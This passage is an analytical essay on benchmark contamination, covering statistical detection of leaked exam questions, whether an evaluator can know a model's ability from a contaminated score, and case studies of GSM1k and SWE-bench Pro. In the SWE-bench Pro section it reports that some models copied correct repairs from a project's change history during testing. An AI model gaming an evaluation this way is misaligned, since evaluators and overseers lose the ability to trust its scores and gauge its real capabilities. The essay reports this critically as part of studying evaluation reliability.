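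### Finding candidates who had the questions

If examiners know which questions leaked, they can compare each candidate's performance on those questions and on secure ones. A strong candidate should do well on both sets, while one who had seen the leaked questions beforehand should do much better on the leaked set.

Suppose an exam has 20 questions that appeared on a website and 40 new ones, all equally hard. A candidate gets 18 of the leaked questions right and 20 of the new ones, which makes 38 right and 22 wrong overall. If the leak made no difference to this candidate, the 38 right answers are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 60 questions. The probability that at least 18 of them fall among the leaked 20 is

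P(X ≥ 18) = Σ C(38, k) · C(22, 20 − k) / C(60, 20), summed over k from 18 to 20.

This comes to about 0.002, or one in 490. That is strong evidence against one candidate, but if 10,000 honest people take the exam, about 20 of them could look this suspicious by chance. The leaked questions may also have been easier than the new ones, so examiners need to know how candidates who had not seen them do on each question.

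They also need an accurate list of what leaked. LSAC's *Comparison Study of Item Preknowledge Detectors*, from the council that runs the American law school admission test, compared eight detection statistics on simulated exams. It found that, of the factors it varied, errors in the list of leaked questions did the most damage. Suppose the candidate in the example had seen only 10 of the 20 questions on the list, and got all 10 right along with half of the other listed questions and half of the new ones. The scores would then be 15 of 20 and 20 of 40, and the probability of a gap at least that large by chance would rise to about 0.056, or one in 18, which is too high for an examiner to act on.

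Response times can also suggest that a candidate has seen a question before, since recognizing a question takes less time than working it out. Qian et al. (2016) used one sample of candidates to estimate how long each question in a licensing exam should take, then looked in a second sample for response times that didn't fit. They found two possibly leaked questions among 111 and two candidates out of 1,172 with some signs of preknowledge. In a second licensing exam they found neither. Chance may explain so few flagged candidates.

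Honest candidates can also produce odd patterns. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL scores cancelled due to inconsistent performance* reproduces a letter in which ETS canceled a score from December 2024. The candidate did very well in reading and listening, did very badly in speaking, and finished one section very quickly. Preknowledge would explain these results, but so might years of reading English with little practice speaking it.

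### How far the comparison with models goes

OpenAI and others have compared contamination to showing students a test beforehand. The comparison holds for generalization, because a benchmark score, like an exam mark, is meant to indicate performance on many questions that weren't on the test. Bordt and colleagues' model, which did far better on the questions it had trained on than on the rest, was like the candidate who got 18 of 20 leaked questions right. The remedies are also similar. LiveMathBench's new problems served the same purpose as a paper GRE that ETS used once and retired.

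People and models differ most in how much they can memorize. Many radiology trainees assembled the recalls over at least 15 years, and each new trainee still had to learn them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce nearly all of HumanEval along with everything else it had learned. A published bank of 1,000 driving questions works partly because most people find it easier to learn the rules of the road than 1,000 separate answers. A model can memorize the separate answers with little extra training, so publishing a benchmark's whole question bank would not protect it in the same way.

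A physician who solicits exam questions chooses to do so, and ABIM can punish that choice. A model trained on a leaked question made no such choice. Its developers selected the training text and may not have known what was in it, so the reused GRE is a better guide than the ABIM sanctions. Developers who choose training data to raise a particular score are more like the teachers in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, who could inflate scores without seeing the questions.

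People and models also differ when they retake a test. People remember their first attempt, and the practice may help them. A finished model's attempts don't affect each other, so testers can reword each question as often as they like, which no examiner could do with one candidate. However, a testing body can retire a question, while a public benchmark often stays the same for years as developers run successive versions of their models on it. Developers can keep whichever version scores best, which can favor versions that suit the test's quirks even if no model has trained on it.

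When a person's score is withdrawn, there is usually other evidence of what they know. In 2002 the GRE's governing board told deans to judge applicants by their transcripts, essays and letters of recommendation as well. Graduates whose licensing scores are void have still been through medical school, so examiners can assume they know a lot of ordinary medicine. Similar assumptions are riskier with a model. Its training text covers far more than any school curriculum, but nobody has examined the model along the way, and it can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it in ways that people don't. If a benchmark score is void, an evaluator may have little other evidence except other benchmarks, which may also have leaked.

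## Can an evaluator know what a model can do from a contaminated score?

A partly leaked benchmark can still lead an evaluator to a true belief about a model. Suppose an evaluator, Maya, gives a model 1,000 mathematics problems and it gets 800 right. The developer says it filters test questions out of its training text, and Maya has no reason to doubt this. She concludes that the model can solve most problems of this kind.

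In fact, the training text contained 300 of the problems with their answers. The model got 285 of those right, or 95 percent, and 515 of the other 700. So it can solve most new problems, and Maya's belief is true and justified. But more than a third of the right answers she based it on were to problems the model had already seen.

In a more extreme version, all 1,000 problems leaked and the model recited its 800 right answers. By coincidence, it could also have solved about three quarters of any new set of problems. Maya's belief is again true and justified, but a model with no mathematical skill could have produced the same score. This is a clear Gettier case, like Smith's belief about the coins. Her actual case is harder to judge, because the score also includes 515 right answers to new problems. Those would have been good evidence by themselves, but she can't tell them apart from the rest.

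### How much the leak added

If a share f of the problems leaked, the model got a share l of those right, and its overall score is s, then its score on the clean problems is

c = (s − f · l) / (1 − f).

For Maya's model this is (0.80 − 0.3 × 0.95) / 0.7, or 73.6 percent. The leak inflated the score by about 6.4 percentage points, so some beliefs she might hold are true and others are false.

| What Maya might believe | Is it true? |
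|---|---|
| The model can solve more than half of such problems | Yes |
| It can solve more than 70 percent | Yes |
| It can solve about 80 percent | No |
| It is better than a rival that got 760 right with no leaked problems | No |

The last two beliefs are false, so they can't be knowledge. Only the first two raise the question of luck, and the second is only narrowly true. If 40 percent of the problems had leaked and the other figures had stayed the same, the clean score would have been exactly 70 percent. With half of them leaked, it would have been 65 percent. The 73.6 percent figure also comes from only 700 problems, so chance alone could have moved it by about three points either way.

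The calculation also assumes that the leaked problems were no easier than the others. Easy problems may be more likely to leak, because people use them as examples. If the model would have solved 85 percent of the leaked problems without seeing them first, the leak added only three points to its score, and the model's real rate on all the problems is 77 percent.

### Reaching a truth through a falsehood

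On the view that knowledge can't rest on a false premise, whether Maya knows the model can solve more than 70 percent depends on how she reasons. If she thinks "it can solve about 80 percent, so it can solve more than 70 percent", her premise is false, so she doesn't know the conclusion. If she goes straight from "it got 800 right" to "it can solve more than 70 percent", she has stated no false premise. It would be odd if knowledge depended on whether she included the intermediate step.

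It would be too strict to deny that she had knowledge in either case because she arguably also relied on an unstated assumption that the model had never seen the problems. If just one of the 1,000 problems had leaked, that assumption would still be false, although the score would be off by at most a tenth of a point. Few public benchmarks are free of leaked problems, so by that standard evaluators would learn almost nothing from them.

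Some philosophers reject the ban on false premises altogether. In 2005 Ted Warfield described a lecturer who counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52, because he counted one person twice after they changed seats. He surely knows that he has enough handouts, even though he inferred it from a false belief.

Martin Montminy accepts that people like the lecturer know their conclusions, but argues in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* that their knowledge doesn't come from the false belief. The lecturer also has the true belief that there are roughly 53 people in the room, and Montminy holds that his knowledge comes from that. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends Warfield's reading and argues that rejecting it has significant drawbacks.

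Branden Fitelson tried to strengthen Warfield's side with cases in which the premise would have been a *bad* basis had it been true, according to *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma*. Suppose that a 53rd person would have come only to play a prank that made counting impossible. The lecturer's belief that there were 53 people would then have been true, but he would have been guessing. (Luzzi, though he agrees with Warfield about the original cases, doesn't think that Fitelson's succeed.)

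Whichever side is right, the lecturer was wrong by only one person and had 48 handouts to spare, while Maya's estimate was wrong by 6.4 points and she had 10 to spare. A careful person rarely miscounts a small audience by 48, but nothing about Maya's method kept the leak from being larger. Her belief that the model can solve more than 70 percent of such problems could easily have been false, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge. A weaker belief, that it can solve more than 30 percent, would have been false only if more than about 77 percent of the problems had leaked. Even a leak that large can happen, since ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had stored nearly all of HumanEval.

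Peter Klein's account, on which the man who misremembered the day his secretary spoke to him still has knowledge, seems to credit Maya with knowledge too easily. Her false belief that the rate is about 80 percent entails the true belief that it is above 70 percent, which the score appears to support. But the same is true in the extreme version, where the model recited every answer, so something more is needed to separate the two versions.

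### Before and after the leak comes out

An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the belief, as news of the leak does for Maya. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false, as a poor score on new problems would be.

Before Maya hears about the leak, she has no defeater, and her belief is justified. But in 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge also requires that no truth would destroy the person's justification if they learned it. Learning about the leak would destroy Maya's justification, so on the simplest version of this view she doesn't know what the model can do, even while the leak is secret.

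The simplest version is too strict because truths can be misleading. Suppose that no problem had leaked, but someone had posted a convincing false rumor of a leak. It would be true that the rumor existed, and learning this would have shaken Maya's confidence, but surely a rumor she never read can't deprive her of knowledge. A natural repair is to ask whether her justification would survive if she learned *all* the facts about the score. It would survive in the original case, because she would learn that the model got 515 of the 700 new problems right, but not in the extreme version, where there were no new problems.

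| View | Does she know that the rate is above 70 percent while the leak is secret? |
|---|---|
| No false premises, counting unstated assumptions | No, because she assumes that the problems were new |
| Knowledge can come from a falsehood | Only if the leak could not easily have been much larger |
| No truth would undermine her justification | No, because the leak would |
| All the facts about the score together would support her | Yes, though only just |

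Once Maya hears that an unknown number of problems leaked, she doesn't know on any of these views. Her belief is as true as before, but she has lost her justification for it, which they all require.

An evaluator can infer much more from a contaminated score if she knows the size of the leak than if she only knows that there was one. If she is told that exactly 300 problems leaked, at most 300 of the model's right answers can have come from them. The model must then have solved at least 500 of the other 700, or 71.4 percent, which is still above 70 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. If she also learns which problems leaked, she can compute the model's score on the other 700, which is 73.6 percent, and check whether the leaked problems were easier.

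### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of the public benchmark GSM8K, without help from language models. Researchers could then compare many models' scores on the two sets.

To match GSM8K's difficulty, the writers of the new problems each saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that took the same number of steps. Other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, while guessing would get 20 percent. Two models released before GSM8K, which can't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

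| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The largest drop was 8 points. Many accounts of the study, including one by Al-Lawati and colleagues, give 13 because that was the figure in the first version. Between the two versions, the researchers reduced the set from 1,250 problems to 1,205 and allowed the models longer answers after noticing that the old limit had cut some off mid-reasoning.

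Leading models' scores barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either these models could reason well enough not to need memorized answers, or their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. They lean toward the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered data carefully for only its largest model.

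An evaluator who trusted GSM8K would have believed, correctly, that GPT-4 could solve about nine in ten school arithmetic problems. Whether this was knowledge depends partly on how we describe the evaluator's method. Believing GSM8K scores in general often led to errors of several points. The benchmark overstated performance by more than three points for 19 of the 63 models in the study, and it put Math-Shepherd ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although Claude was ahead by 7 points on new problems. Believing only the scores of leading models was quite accurate, but nobody had checked this before 2024.

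Zhang and colleagues report that suspicion of contamination was also already widespread. An evaluator who had heard of it had a reason to doubt the score (a defeater) and needed to answer it. Such evaluators still seem to have known roughly what GPT-4 could do, because even an 8-point error would have left it above 80 percent. They did not know that the true figure was about 91 percent and not 85 until someone wrote new problems.

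The drops also don't measure contamination alone. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, though the model didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers trained it with a reward model that scored steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems.

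The wording of the prompt could affect a score much more than a leak. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7 percent on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0 percent with a different one. An evaluator who used only the standard prompt would have badly underestimated the model, whether or not its training data contained the questions.

### SWE-bench Pro

The replacement for a contaminated benchmark may also be unsound. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of its faulty tests and leaked solutions, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

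SWE-bench Pro was designed to resist contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licenses, which make it legally harder for developers to train commercial models on the code. A separate private set uses code from startups. At launch, leading models solved about 23 percent of the public tasks, compared with more than 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also ran its contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro. It found a few milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete official repair.

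Within eight months of launch, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied the correct repair from the project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. These models had not necessarily memorized the repairs, since they could look them up during the test.

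In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A team of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. It reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks less closely, so some of them may also have faults.

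Some of the faults make scores too low, as the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified did. In one task, the description asked for one space, but the hidden test required two. Others make scores too high because the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 percent.

If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, good guesses, or prior knowledge of the repair may explain those passes. The model's pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72 to 100 percent. Even the lower limit reflects the model's ability only if it found the repairs for the sound tasks itself, which is doubtful given the copying.

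Someone who adopted SWE-bench Pro in the spring on OpenAI's advice had good reason to trust it, because OpenAI had relevant expertise and had just criticized its own earlier benchmark. By the summer, they had two reasons to doubt it, one about copying and one about broken tasks. Another search for memorized answers would not have revealed either problem.

OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome. Its Codex tool with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the Artificial Analysis index. After the index switched to another benchmark, Codex's index score rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8. This is a reason to check the audit independently, but Artificial Analysis brought the copying to light before OpenAI published its findings.

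### What restores knowledge, and what each remedy leaves open

*Fresh questions* remove most of the luck, because a model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when it was trained. But they are expensive. GSM1k cost about $180,000, and about a third of the 2,108 problems people wrote for it failed because a second person got a different answer. They also don't stay fresh for long. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that constantly changing the questions makes it hard to compare models over time.

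Questions that arise naturally after training ended are cheaper, but there may be few of them. If a model solves 22 of the 30 problems in a new competition, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 57 to 89 percent. Fresh questions also don't rule out soft contamination, since a model may have practiced on very similar problems.

*Private questions* stay useful longer. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, with trained reviewers grading the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of work. To test a model, the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them. Zhang and colleagues held back some extra problems in case GSM1k leaked this way. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

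Makers of public benchmarks can also password-protect the files or add a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove copies from their training text. The marker helps only if developers look for it, and someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the marker out.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it computes intermediate results, which it then uses to write the answer. The researchers would publish these results instead of the question's text. A model can answer from them, but standard training needs the text. One model can't use another's intermediate results, so each question would need translating for every new model. A low score might then come from a bad translation, and an evaluator couldn't easily tell. People couldn't read the published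 questions either, so mistakes in them would be harder to spot.

Measuring the effect of exposure, as Singh did in LeakScale, would let Maya correct the score she already has. If exposure raised her model's accuracy from 85 to 95 percent on the leaked problems, and those made up 30 percent of the benchmark, she could subtract three points from its overall score. But she would need to retrain the model, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial systems, and know how often each answer appeared in the original training text.

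Independent evidence can support a belief about what a model can do even if its benchmark score is worthless. For example, Maya might see the model solve problems from her own work that nobody had answered before. A second public benchmark is weaker support because it may have leaked too, in which case both scores could be inflated and their agreement wouldn't show that either is accurate.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no one should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. For Maya, that second score is the 515 out of 700. Its reliability depends on how well the search found leaked problems, and exact matching misses many reworded copies. If 100 of the 700 "clean" problems had also leaked, the correction would still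 be too small.

Testers can sometimes remove a source of error more directly. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its testers cut off network access and delete the part of a project's history that contains the human-written fix. This stops a model from looking up the answer during the test, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

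### Dismissing ability that is real

An evaluator can also react too strongly to a leak. GPT-4 solved 92.3 percent of the new problems. Someone who had dismissed GSM8K scores as worthless in early 2024, because the questions were all over the web, would have been wrong to conclude that it couldn't do school arithmetic.

Even the models whose scores dropped most kept most of their ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points, but it still solved about half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with an inflated score is weaker than it looked, but not necessarily weak.

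An evaluator who takes contamination as evidence that a model lacks an ability mistakes an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one. Suppose that before the test Maya thought there was a 60 percent chance that the model could solve most such problems, and the score raised her estimate to 95 percent. If she learns that every question leaked, she should return to about 60 percent, because the score is no longer evidence of the model's ability. She should go lower only if the leak is itself a sign of weakness, for example if the developer deliberately trained on the test because the model had been failing it.

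Broken tests can also hide ability. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, some of the tasks that models failed were probably ones they had solved.

Whether it is worse to trust a contaminated score or dismiss it depends on what the evaluator has to decide. A company that buys a coding tool because of an inflated score wastes money and finds out fairly soon. But developers also use evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI, for example, uses them in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. If a test of such a capability has leaked, an evaluator who dismisses a high score and assumes the model is harmless may release it without the safeguards it needs. Until someone runs a clean test, it is safer to plan for a model as capable as its score suggests.
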